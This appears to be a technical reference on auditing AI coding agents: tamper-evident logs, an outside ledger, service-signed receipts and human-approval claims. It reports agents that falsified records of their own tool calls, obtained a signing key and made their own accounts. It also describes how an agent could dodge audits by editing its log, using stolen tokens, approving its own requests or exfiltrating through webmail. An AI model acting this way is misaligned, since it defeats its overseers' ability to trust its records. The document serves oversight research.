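In those tests somebody changed the log after the run. To test a harness that writes a false log during the run, the researchers modified aider and ran it 28 more times. In 14 runs it left the model's first reply out of the log. In the other 14 it added a paragraph that the model had not produced, with the claim that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. The harness also kept a hash chain over its log, and the chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

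A hash chain breaks only if an entry changes after the harness has hashed it. If a harness never runs the tests but writes "212 passed" as entry 2, the entry is already false when the harness computes h2, so a checker who recomputes h2 later gets the same hash. Omissions also go undetected. If the harness leaves a test run out of the log and records the next event as entry 2, the chain is one entry shorter but still valid.

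Signing the log wouldn't have helped, and neither would storing the latest hash somewhere the harness can't write, because both would have preserved the false version. As Crosby and Wallach explain in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tamper evidence protects events recorded before the logger becomes untrustworthy, so it protects nothing if the logger is untrustworthy from the first entry. The 28 passes therefore demonstrate a limit that follows from the definition of a hash chain. A related mistake is to treat evidence as sufficient because a log exists and has the right format. Solozobov's *DEMM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether records are good enough for audits, calls this the container fallacy.

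The models' responses to the false logs depended on the question. When the researchers asked what had happened, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented paragraph in all 14 cases, correctly labelling it as the agent's own words. When they asked whether the log was a faithful account, it objected to all 14 and identified the false sentence each time. That sentence may have been easy to doubt because it described a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the log. But Claude Sonnet 5 also objected to 5 of 13 honest logs and only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, so its objections did little to distinguish logs with omissions from honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro objected to 11 of 14 honest logs, the same number as for logs with the invented paragraph.

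### A ledger outside the harness

The researchers' remedy is a second writer, made up of two small programs that run outside the harness. Both add entries to a shared ledger, a database table in which they can insert rows but not change or delete them. One program copies the harness's log as it grows, which exposes any later edit. The other records the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that run, and the files that change. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public timestamping service dates the latest hash.

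Other researchers had already watched agents from outside. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) monitored network traffic and the operating system's kernel to link a model's messages to their effects on the machine. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that monitoring only shell commands misses the files an agent reads and edits with its built-in tools, and had to add the harness's own event stream. Dai and colleagues record the traffic between the harness and the model, which has to include built-in tool calls, so they don't rely on the harness to report them.

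Their own addition is a program that compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions:

| | In the ledger | Not in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| **In the log** | The two agree | Possible fabrication or rewrite |
| **Not in the log** | Possible omission | Neither record shows it |

This comparison reported all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs in the 28 false runs, and nothing in the 28 ordinary aider logs from the primary runs.

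Searching the log for something in the ledger is fairly simple. Checking the log's contents against the ledger is harder, because every harness stores its log in a different format, and some log things they never send to the model. For example, a harness may log the output of an agent's last command after the conversation with the model has ended. The program needs a rule for each format and a list of exemptions for cases like this.

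Those rules make the first test hard to interpret. On the 115 altered primary logs the comparison found 98 alterations, but the researchers had written the rules while looking at these logs, and they scored each altered copy against its clean original, which an investigator wouldn't have. They later ran stricter tests in which the program read each log alone:

| Logs | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
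|---|---|---|
| Held-out logs from the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs | 109 of 115 | 4 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs with three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs with cline and opencode, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The held-out result is weaker than it looks because the researchers named only three kinds of exemption before reading these logs and added others afterwards. With only those three, the program would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs.

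The result on 84 runs is much better evidence, because the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before those logs existed. With zero false alarms in 84 logs, the true rate could still be up to about 3.5%. The program flagged every log that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different run, so the lack of false alarms wasn't merely the result of lax checks. Five of the successes in the last row count only because the researchers corrected the scoring script for opencode's database format after seeing the result.

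The ledger helped the model readers much less. On the primary runs, they named the fault about as often with both the ledger and the log as with the log alone. Claude Sonnet 5's share of witnessed quotations rose by 12.4 points, and the other two readers' by 5.2. On the GPT-5.5 runs, Claude Sonnet 5's share rose by 6.2 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's barely changed. A company that keeps a ledger should therefore have a program compare the two records, not just give both to a reviewer. The overhead is modest. The proxy that records the model traffic added about a millisecond per call, and the ledgers took up nearly three times as much space as the logs.

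### Gaps that nobody planted

The comparison also found omissions in logs that nobody had altered, nearly all of them in SWE-agent's logs. In SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved logs. At least one call was missing in 19 of the runs.

Of the missing calls, 21 were lost because SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, SWE-agent rejects them, prompts the model to try again, and saves neither the rejected calls nor the error message. Another 14 contained a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the researchers couldn't explain the last two. The same thing happened in 12 of SWE-agent's runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. SWE-agent also once stored its own timeout message as if the model had written it.

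Across all three sets, 33 of 365 unaltered logs had a gap or a wrong attribution that could mislead a reader, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. Because SWE-agent refused the missing calls, the logs probably still include everything the agent did. But they leave out some of what it tried to do, and failed attempts can matter to an investigator. In the July incidents, much of what METR learned about the agents' motives came from what they had tried and why.

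### Faults of the harness and acts of the agent

No agent in this study tried to falsify anything. The researchers planted the false entries, and the gaps in SWE-agent's logs come from how people programmed it. But in July, METR found agents that had falsified the record of their own tool calls. A missing entry can look the same whether the software or the agent caused it, so an investigator who found one in a SWE-agent log might wrongly suspect the agent of hiding something.

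The ledger can help separate the two, because it contains a running copy of the log as well as the model traffic. If a tool call is in the traffic but not in the copy, the harness failed to write it. If it is in the copy but not in the final log, it was removed later, possibly by the agent. This reasoning fails if the agent had already changed the harness.

Whether an agent could do either depends on its permissions. Aider keeps its chat history in an ordinary text file in the project folder it edits. An agent that can run commands there with the user's permissions can normally change that file. In capability terms, the agent holds a reference to its own log as well as to the code it was asked to fix. Anthropic's Managed Agents avoids this by storing the session log outside the sandbox.

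### What the ledger misses

When the same false statement reaches both the model and the log, the two records agree. The researchers tested this case by modifying mini-SWE-agent to report a failed test as a pass to both. The modification took effect in 11 of 14 runs. They caught all 11 by comparing the log with the exit code that the sandbox had recorded, which showed a failure where the log showed a pass. An exit code is a number that a program gives the operating system when it finishes, and zero means that it succeeded. The check raised no alarms in 14 normal runs.

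An exit code shows only what the test program reported to the operating system. The doctored test program from the date-handling example could print "212 passed" and return zero, and the log, the model traffic and the exit code would all be consistent. The ledger can show that the harness copied the output accurately, but somebody still has to check whether the agent changed the tests. The ledger also records file changes, so a reviewer would at least have a trustworthy list of test files to inspect.

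The comparison matches text, so it can also miss a false entry made from genuine text. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger and had it try 100 times to get a false entry past the program. All 65 attempts that contained new text failed, but the other 35, which reused text the model had really written, all passed. After the researchers changed the rule, the program caught all 50 attempts in a second round, including 19 that reused genuine text. The program doesn't verify messages attributed to the user, so a harness could invent an instruction from Alice and the comparison wouldn't flag it.

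The tests also lack variety. Every task was a small or medium-sized bug fix that ended within minutes, whereas some of the July transcripts were millions of tokens long. The test with 28 false logs used only aider, which had a single exchange with the user in each run.

The researchers registered 59 predictions before their later experiments, of which 45 held and 11 failed. For example, they expected false test passes to leave at least half of the bugs unfixed, but the agents fixed 12 of 14. They also underestimated how much storage the ledger would need. In an earlier test, they predicted that the comparison would find 90% of held-out fabrications when it had the clean originals, but it found 29 of 34, or 85%. They added some measures, including the witnessed share, after seeing results, so those figures are more exploratory than the registered ones.

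### If the agent can reach the ledger

In the primary runs, very little stopped a harness from forging the ledger too. Both outside programs used the same database login, which the harness inherited from its environment, so it could have inserted rows that appeared to come from the independent observer. It could also have bypassed the proxy to contact a model. None of the five harnesses did so, but a harness that did could have made the log and ledger show the same false account.

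This is another example of ambient authority. The harness didn't need to write to the ledger as the observer, but it could because of where it ran. A command the agent ran might also have inherited the login.

The researchers fixed this before the GPT-5.5 runs. They gave each writer its own login, which could add rows only under that writer's name, and ran the harness in a closed network whose only exit was the proxy. No connection got out any other way in 84 runs. They also repeated the 28 false runs under these conditions and got the same results. This shows that the separation works with harnesses that don't attack it. Nobody tested a harness or an agent that was trying to break through, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

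Even with this separation, whoever runs the database can turn off its protections or empty the table, so outsiders have to trust the operator. The model provider's own copies of the calls offer a partial check, because neither the operator nor the agent controls them. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the provider had stored all 708 calls, and every copy matched the proxy's record exactly. For cline and opencode, the provider returned only about three quarters of the calls. These copies also cover only the conversation with the model. For the agent's other actions, the equivalent would be a receipt from the service that carried them out.

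## Receipts signed by the service an agent calls

The ledger in the last section runs on the operator's machines, so outsiders have to trust the operator. The service that carried out the agent's request can also provide a record. When an agent opens a pull request, for example, the code host has direct evidence of what it received, regardless of what the agent's log contains. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello (Spanish for a seal or stamp) in which services sign receipts for the requests they handle. Each service signs with its own key, which neither the agent nor the company running it ever holds.

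Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network. A lost AirTag can't report its own location, but iPhones that pass it can, and they encrypt their reports so that only the tag's owner can read them.

### One request, from the token to the owner's check

Suppose Alice's coding agent runs on a hosting company's platform, and the code host it uses has adopted Sello. Alice has two encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message to her with the public key, but reading it takes the private key, which she keeps. The agent opens a pull request:

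1. The agent sends the request with an authorization token. The token contains Alice's public key and a list of logs to use, and its issuer has signed the whole token.
2. The code host checks the issuer's signature, then opens the pull request or refuses.
3. The code host writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with Alice's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
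5. It submits the signed receipt to a public log, which adds it and returns a proof of having done so.
6. Later, Alice computes the hash of the token and asks the log for all entries with that hash.
7. For each entry, she checks the log's proof, finds the code host's public key in a registry of services, checks the signature, and decrypts the receipt.

The code host has never dealt with Alice, so it needs a way to learn her public key. If the agent were free to choose the key, it could supply the wrong one, and Alice couldn't read the receipts. If the key is inside a signed token, the agent can't change it without invalidating the signature.

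Encryption lets the log be public, but observers can still see the token's hash in each entry and which service signed it, so they could count how often one token is used at each service.

The receipt has only a hash of the pull request's text, so Alice can't read the text from it. She needs a copy from elsewhere, perhaps the agent's own log. She can then hash that copy and check whether the result matches the hash in the receipt. Figuera suggests comparing agents' logs with receipts in this way to find discrepancies, but hasn't built a tool to do it.

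### How a log proves that it contains a receipt

To check one entry in a hash chain, Alice would have to recompute the chain from some point she already trusts. Public logs use a Merkle tree instead, which combines hashes in pairs. With four receipts, the tree looks like this:

```text
             root
           /      \
        N12        N34
       /   \      /   \
     L1    L2   L3    L4
```

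L1 to L4 are the hashes of the four receipts. N12 is the hash of L1 and L2 together, N34 is the hash of L3 and L4, and the root is the hash of N12 and N34.

If receipt 3 is Alice's, the log sends her an inclusion proof made up of two hashes, L4 and N12. She does the rest:

1. She hashes her receipt to get L3.
2. She hashes L3 with L4 to get N34.
3. She hashes N12 with N34 to get the root.

If the result matches the log's published root, her receipt is in the tree. Replacing receipt 3 with another would change L3, and therefore N34 and the root. Alice doesn't need to see the other receipts. The proof stays short as the log grows because doubling the number of entries adds one hash, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

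*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) gives the exact rules for such a tree. Before hashing, the program puts a 0 byte in front of a leaf's data and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

The log's operator could still rebuild the whole tree with a receipt missing and publish a new root, or show Alice one tree and an investigator another. Sello therefore requires independent witnesses to sign the root as well, so the operator can't quietly replace it.

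### Why a forger needs a service's key

An agent can write a false receipt and submit it to the log, but without the code host's private key it can't produce a signature that passes Alice's check. This holds even if the agent controls its own machine, its logs and its network connection. Figuera assumes that the attacker has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key, and that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest.

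The receipts also depend on the keys used to sign the registry and to issue tokens. Whoever signs the registry could list a key of their own under the code host's name and forge receipts with it. Whoever issues tokens could give the agent a token with a different encryption key, and Alice could then neither find nor read the receipts. If the hosting company controls either key, Alice has to trust that company again. Figuera describes the registry, currently a signed file, as a stopgap.

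Services also have to protect their signing keys from the agents that call them. In the copy of *sello*'s documentation on Pkg Stats, the service reads its key from an environment variable. If one of the service's tools runs shell commands for agents, those commands might inherit the variable, and an agent could then sign receipts as the service. The risk is realistic, since OpenAI's agents obtained a package store's signing key in July.

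### How log time limits the damage from a stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the code host's signing key at 10:00, and the registry lists the key as revoked from 14:00. The thief can write any time in a forged receipt, but can't make the log record it as having arrived earlier than it did. Sello therefore uses the log's time to decide whether to accept a receipt:

| Receipt | Time in the receipt | Time in the log | Accepted? |
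|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 09:00 | 09:00 | Yes |
| Forged before the revocation | 09:00 | 11:00 | Yes |
| Forged after the revocation | 09:00 | 15:00 | No |

If Alice relied on the time in the receipt, she would accept all three. With log time, the thief can make acceptable receipts only between 10:00 and 14:00, and the genuine receipts from before the theft remain valid. The two-hour gap in the second row might make Alice suspicious, but the rule doesn't reject that receipt. Her copy of the registry may also be up to 24 hours old, so she could miss a revocation for up to a day.

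Stolen keys do more damage in formats without an outside log. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft posted at the Internet Engineering Task Force, provides no way to tell genuine old receipts from backdated ones, so a key theft casts doubt even on receipts from earlier years.

### Measured costs

In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28, based on ten runs of 1,000 receipts each. The slowest 1% took at least about 1.5 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to verify. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes, however long the original request was.

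Creating receipts would take little processor time for most services, but more for a busy one. At 1,000 requests per second, it would use 45% of one processor core. An owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

The tests ran on an Apple M2 laptop that was also running other programs, so a dedicated server might do better. But the log was a mock-up inside the same program, so the figures leave out the network delay of reaching a public log and the time the log takes to add an entry. Figuera recommends submitting receipts in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait. A service that crashed after answering the agent but before submitting the receipt could then lose the receipt. The project's documentation lists checking proofs from Rekor, Sigstore's public log, as future work.

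### Actions that produce no receipt for the owner

An agent that deletes a file in its own sandbox calls no outside service, so no service can sign a receipt. The same is true of the test run in the date-handling example. A code host could confirm that the agent had opened a pull request, but not that 212 tests had passed.

Services that haven't adopted Sello don't sign receipts, and Figuera writes that adoption in 2026 is zero, so for now Alice can't conclude anything from an empty log. Services pay the costs and have little reason to take part, since neither the law nor their customers require it. Figuera hopes that regulators will demand receipts, that payment systems will settle payments only when there is a receipt, or that customers will pay more for services that provide them.

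Figuera also suggests that a few chosen services publish regular "heartbeat" receipts, whether or not the agent calls them. If these stopped, Alice would know that something was blocking receipts. But the heartbeats would continue while an agent used services that issue no receipts, so they wouldn't reveal its actions there.

A participating service may still send the receipt to someone other than the person running the agent. The service encrypts each receipt for the owner named in the token it received, and Alice searches for receipts with the hash of her own token. If her agent uses a token stolen from Bob, the receipt goes to Bob. During the July incidents, agents used stolen credentials and accounts they had created themselves, so receipts for those actions probably wouldn't have reached the organizations running the agents.

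### Receipts that the log withholds

An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log has returned every receipt that matches a search. If the log holds twenty receipts for Alice's token and returns only ten, all ten still pass every check.

This could happen without dishonesty. A log may store an entry correctly but leave it out of its search index. Rekor, for example, doesn't index every field, so searching it by token hash may require extra software. Alice might also search one log when the service used another.

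Figuera describes three remedies, none of which the current version of Sello includes:

- The log could sign a statement that its answer includes every match up to a certain entry. If someone later found a missing receipt, the statement would be evidence against the log.
- Alice could download the whole log and search it herself. At 467 bytes per receipt, a single service with 1,000 requests per second would add about 40 GB a day, so this would be expensive.
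- The service could submit each receipt to several independent logs. To hide a receipt, all of them would have to withhold it.

The third remedy seems the most practical for an owner with modest resources, but it multiplies the storage needed and still depends on the service submitting the receipt.

### Dishonest services and improper requests

Sello can't detect a false receipt from a service that cooperates with the agent's operator, because the service signs it with a genuine key. If an action should have involved several services, Alice can check whether the others issued receipts too, but she can't do this when only one service took part.

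A service could also sign two receipts for the same event to make it look as though the agent acted twice. Owners' software treats matching receipts from the same second as one event. This catches exact copies, but a dishonest service could put a later time on the second receipt.

Laundering is still possible when the service is honest. If the agent's pull request falsely reports that every test passed, the code host still signs an accurate receipt for it. Alice can prove what the agent asked for, but the receipt doesn't show whether the statement is true or whether anyone wanted the pull request. The receipt would look the same if a prompt injection had caused the request. It also identifies the agent only by a value derived from the token, so agents that share a token have the same identity in their receipts.

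### Designs in which somebody else signs

Most other receipt systems put the signing key on the operator's side, usually because the operator can then start using them without anyone else's cooperation:

| Who signs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Ties each record to a particular agent | The agent can sign false records or leave some out |
| The software that runs the agent | Can show that a tool call the model reports really happened | A compromised runtime can forge records |
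| The operator's proxy | Sees refused calls as well as permitted ones, and needs no changes to the services | The operator controls the key |
| The receiving service | Keeps the key away from the agent and its operator | Works only with services that take part |

Whether agent-signed records are good enough depends on who is under suspicion. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log format with five trust levels. Agents may write and sign their own records at the lowest two. At the higher three, a separate component, such as a gateway, should write them, preferably with its own key. Sharif argues that this component has no incentive to omit or alter records, but if the agent's operator runs the gateway, the operator may want to hide an embarrassing action.

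On receipts from the runtime, Figuera cites Basu's work on models that hallucinate tool calls. If a model invents the result of a search it never ran, a receipt from the runtime can expose the mistake, because nobody suspects the runtime in that case.

Farley's format is mainly for proxies that sit between an agent and its tools. A proxy can record a call it refused, but the tool's server can't, because the call never reaches it. Farley warns, however, that an "allow" receipt records permission and doesn't prove that the tool ran. Sello's receipts provide evidence that it ran, because the service signs them after acting. A company that wanted to know both what its agent attempted and what happened would need records from both the proxy and the service.

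A proxy's receipt can also list evidence from other parties, such as a fund administrator's confirmation that a data transfer was allowed. Farley counts this evidence as independent only if the other party has signed it, the reader got that party's key from elsewhere, and the proxy operator doesn't control that party. IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026) applies a similar condition to receipts that both the caller and the executing agent sign, because the second signature adds little if one company holds both keys.

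Operators can make their own records more convincing by publishing hashes of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* puts these hashes on a public blockchain for about $2.30 per 100,000 events, so two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on which log to trust. Like other tamper-evident logs, it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the operator's machine from adding false entries.

Signet is the closest system to Sello. In his comparison table, Figuera marks it "no" for signing by the receiving service, but he also describes the tool's server signing responses with its own key, so Signet seems to have that feature already. According to Figuera, Signet lacks a public log and encryption to a separate owner's key, so his claim that only Sello combines all the features may still be right.

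Farley lists eleven implementations and more than 10,000 downloads a month, far more than Sello has. But eight come from his own projects, and the other three read receipts, evaluate policies or store entries. A proxy is still easier to start using, because one company can install it alone.

### Work on a standard

Several of these designs are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards for the internet. Anyone can post a draft there, so a draft doesn't imply the IETF's approval. Most drafts expire after six months.

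The IETF has already finished some of the groundwork. Its working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) has published a general design for logging signed statements, and a standard format for the log's proofs became final on 30 June 2026. In these documents, "receipt" means the log's proof that it registered a statement, not a service's account of what an agent did. The design and format work for many kinds of statement and don't specify who should sign records of agents' actions.

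The IETF (2026) slides for the group's meeting on 24 July describe a test relevant to withheld receipts. Participants registered one signed statement with two independent logs that used different methods of proof, and both proofs passed. This suggests that sending receipts to several logs is technically feasible, although nobody tested whether a log would withhold one.

The slides also describe how seven parties tried to make their records work together and found that each had its own rules for turning a record into the exact bytes to hash. If two programs order the fields differently, for instance, they get different hashes for the same record. Without a shared rule, an auditor would need a separate procedure for every format. One participant asked the group to standardize the conversion to bytes and leave the meaning of agents' records to others.

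It is unclear which group would take that on. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session on auditing agents that act for users across several services and organizations, but the IETF declined it on 6 July. At the July meeting, the SCITT group's chairs proposed winding the group down, widening its mandate, or keeping a list of uses for other groups to develop.

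Individual proposals have continued to appear. In August, Toraman (2026) posted a version of *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, and Farley also posted a version of a proposal. On 7 September, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) posted a revision of *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, which was still an individual draft.

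## A claim of human approval tested against three logs

Ledgers and receipts are most useful when people agree beforehand what the records would have to show. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao made up the records for teaching, without running an agent, so the case shows how to reason from records but not how often such claims are false.

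### From a statement to an auditable claim

Nobody can check the firm's statement as it stands, because it doesn't define approval, give a period, or identify the records that would settle the matter. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period it covers;
3. the records required, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
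4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone opens a log. A claim about test results can fail less obviously. CatchBench, a benchmark that Zhao helped create, scores methods for flagging agents whose settings give them more privilege than their task needs. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1. A vendor who cited only that score would have shown very little, because a trivial rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601, and the first set's scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across six sources of data.

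The firm's claim becomes that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. A grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf doesn't satisfy the policy.

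This is narrower than the original statement. P-7 doesn't cover emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email without violating P-7.

Three separate writers produce the records:

| Record | Writer | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | Which emails the agent reports sending |
| Grant log | The authorization server | What a signed-in person approved, and when |
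| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass | Which emails left the firm, with a hash of each attachment |

The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is supported if they show that the auditor has seen every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

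### Five states of the evidence

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent email any address, but the agent's task involves a single outside lawyer, so the agent clearly has more authority than it needs. The configuration also includes an approval step, but it doesn't record any emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

The other four states each concern one email:

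| State and email | Agent log | Grant log | Delivery log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | A user, Alvarez, approved g-5531 | Same recipient and hash as the grant | Met P-7 |
| C, tx-23 | Chat confirmation, no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered to a press address | Violated P-7 |
| D, tx-31 | No grant and no linking identifier | Lost for that hour | Not at issue | Undecidable |
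| E, a fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

State B shows the process working. Alvarez approved the grant at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery a second later. The auditor would still have to find matching records for every other email before declaring the March claim supported.

In State C, the agent's log has a confirmation from Alvarez in the agent's chat window. The agent's software wrote that entry, so it shows only that the software recorded a confirmation under Alvarez's account. P-7 requires a grant, and the authorization server's complete log has none for this email. That one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. Alvarez may have wanted to send it, but the verdict depends only on whether the policy was followed. Zhao recommends having the gateway check for a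 grant before delivery, which would have stopped the email, much as ScopeGate refuses an unlisted bank account.

In State D, the firm lost the relevant hour of the grant log when it moved its storage. The missing hour may have contained a grant for tx-31, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao treats the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. This gives firms an incentive to lose incriminating logs, since a firm that loses one gets a better verdict than a firm that keeps it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. A buyer could settle that in a contract by treating an "undecidable" verdict as a failure.

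The agent log in State E has a valid hash chain and signature, but it lists only three of the four emails the gateway delivered. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway log that identified the program that sent each email would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why an agent's own log can't support the claim

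Zhao's proof about incomplete logs, outlined at the start of this reference, is one case of a more general result. In the model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party may leave actions out of its log but never records one it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records, that fits these assumptions.

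An auditor's rule takes records and returns a verdict on a claim. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true, and "contradicted" only in worlds where the claim is false. Let R(w) be the records the rule reads in world w.

The first step is a lemma. Suppose R(w1) = R(w2), but the claim is true in w1 and false in w2. The rule receives the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in w2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in w1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

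Now suppose that every world could gain a violating action without any change to the independent records that the rule reads. Then a sound rule can never return "supported":

1. Assume that a sound rule returns "supported" in some world w. The claim must then be true in w.
2. Make a second world, w′, by adding one violating action that the audited party leaves out of its log.
3. The independent records stay the same by assumption, and the audited party's log stays the same because of the omission. So R(w) = R(w′).
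4. The claim is true in w and false in w′. By the lemma, the rule must return "undecidable", which contradicts step 1.

An auditor who reads only the agent's log is in this position. Adding the delivery log changes that, because an extra email would leave an extra entry at the gateway, so R(w) would no longer equal R(w′). The auditor could then reach a verdict of "supported", but would still need evidence that people approved the emails.

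A similar proof applies to approval. If the independent records don't show the approval, they can be identical whether Alvarez approved an email or nobody did. The agent's log, including its chat confirmation, can also be identical in both cases, so a reviewer can't use these logs to tell the cases apart. The same problem arises if a grant specifies the recipient but not the attachment, because P-7 requires approval of both.

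Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. One email that the agent definitely sent and a complete grant log with no matching grant are enough, even if other records are missing.

### Why signatures and checkpoints don't help

The firm might respond to State E by protecting the agent's log better. For example, it could sign the latest hash each night and send a copy, called a checkpoint, to an outside company. If someone later rewrote the log, the checkpoint would show that it had been changed.

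Sending a signed hash of the log to an outside company wouldn't expose an email that the agent never logged. If the agent sent three emails and logged all three, the company would receive the signed hash h3. It would receive the same h3 if the agent also sent a fourth email and left it out of the log. The entries, signature and checkpoint are identical in both cases, so the proof still applies. The company is independent, but it holds only a hash of what the audited party submitted.

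The checkpoint, like the hash chain in the *Hearsay* experiment, protects the log's integrity but not its completeness. The auditor needs a record like the gateway's to learn that there should have been four entries.

### Testing the assumptions

Real logs may not fit the model, but weakening its assumptions doesn't make the agent's own log more useful. Weaker assumptions allow more worlds, and a rule must still be sound in Zhao's, so the impossibility result holds. The findings in States B and C are more likely to fail under weaker assumptions.

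State C relies on the agent never logging an action it didn't take. The gateway shows only that somebody sent tx-23 from an account that people may share, and the agent's own log ties the email to the agent. In July, METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their tool calls. An agent has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but a faulty harness could accidentally log an action the agent didn't take.

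A log's independence also depends on keeping certain credentials from the agent, which the model assumes has been done. If the agent can read an administrator's password for the gateway, the delivery log is no longer independent, even though another team runs the gateway. If the agent obtains the authorization server's signing key, as OpenAI's agents obtained a package store's key, it could forge a grant that passes a signature check. An auditor should therefore look for each grant in the server's own log. A forged grant won't be there unless the agent can also write to that log.

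Another assumption is that an approval recorded for Alvarez's account came from Alvarez. An agent that controls Alvarez's browser while Alvarez is signed in could approve its own request. The server would accurately record the account and the time, even though Alvarez had not approved the request.

The gateway also has to be the agent's only way to send anything out. An agent with open internet access could send a document through an outside webmail account, and this might not appear in any of the firm's three logs. AISI's agents created accounts of their own, so this is plausible. The firm would need to restrict the agent's network access before it could treat the delivery log as complete.

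Whether a log's writer counts as independent depends on who is checking the claim. The gateway and the authorization server are independent of the agent's team, which may satisfy the firm's internal auditor. But a client who distrusts the whole firm should treat all three logs as the audited party's own. By the proof above, those logs can't support the claim for that client, who would need an outside record, perhaps from the recipients' mail providers.

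### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which risked raising the cost of compliance. The new dates are:

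- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It didn't change the wording of Article 12 or 14, but they may now cover fewer systems. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where the Act's duties, including logging, can be limited for products where other EU laws already provide equal protection. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

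Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A firm could probably have an agent that logs its own actions automatically and still be unable to show that people approved the agent's emails. Article 12 might not cover the firm's document agent, since whether a system is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to.

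Standards may eventually add detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao had not been able to read either.

### The IETF draft on agent identity

The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the firm's problem. It explains how to apply existing login and authorization standards to agents. One of these is OAuth, in which an authorization server issues grants, as in the firm's case.

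The July version, which the IETF posted as *AI-Auth* (2026), covers agents that ask users for confirmation in the agent's own interface. Such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. The server can ask the user separately, for example through a notification on a phone, so the agent never handles the user's credentials. This would also make it harder for an agent in Alvarez's browser to approve its own request.

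The draft supports the distinction in State C but doesn't determine the verdict. P-7 requires a grant for every external email with an attachment, while the draft leaves such policies to each organization.

Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the phone method doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least the agent's identifier, the action requested and the authorization decision. It doesn't require the action's inputs, so a log could comply by recording that the server authorized "send email" without recording the recipient. In early September, participants on an IETF mailing list discussed how to tie authorization to the specific inputs of a tool call.

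According to the IETF's notes from its July meeting, several people supported adopting the draft as a working-group document, while one objected that it conflated definitions. The group has since adopted it, and a new version replaced the July text in September. Zhao quotes the September version, which keeps the sentence about confirmations. The draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

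### Cost, privacy and approval fatigue

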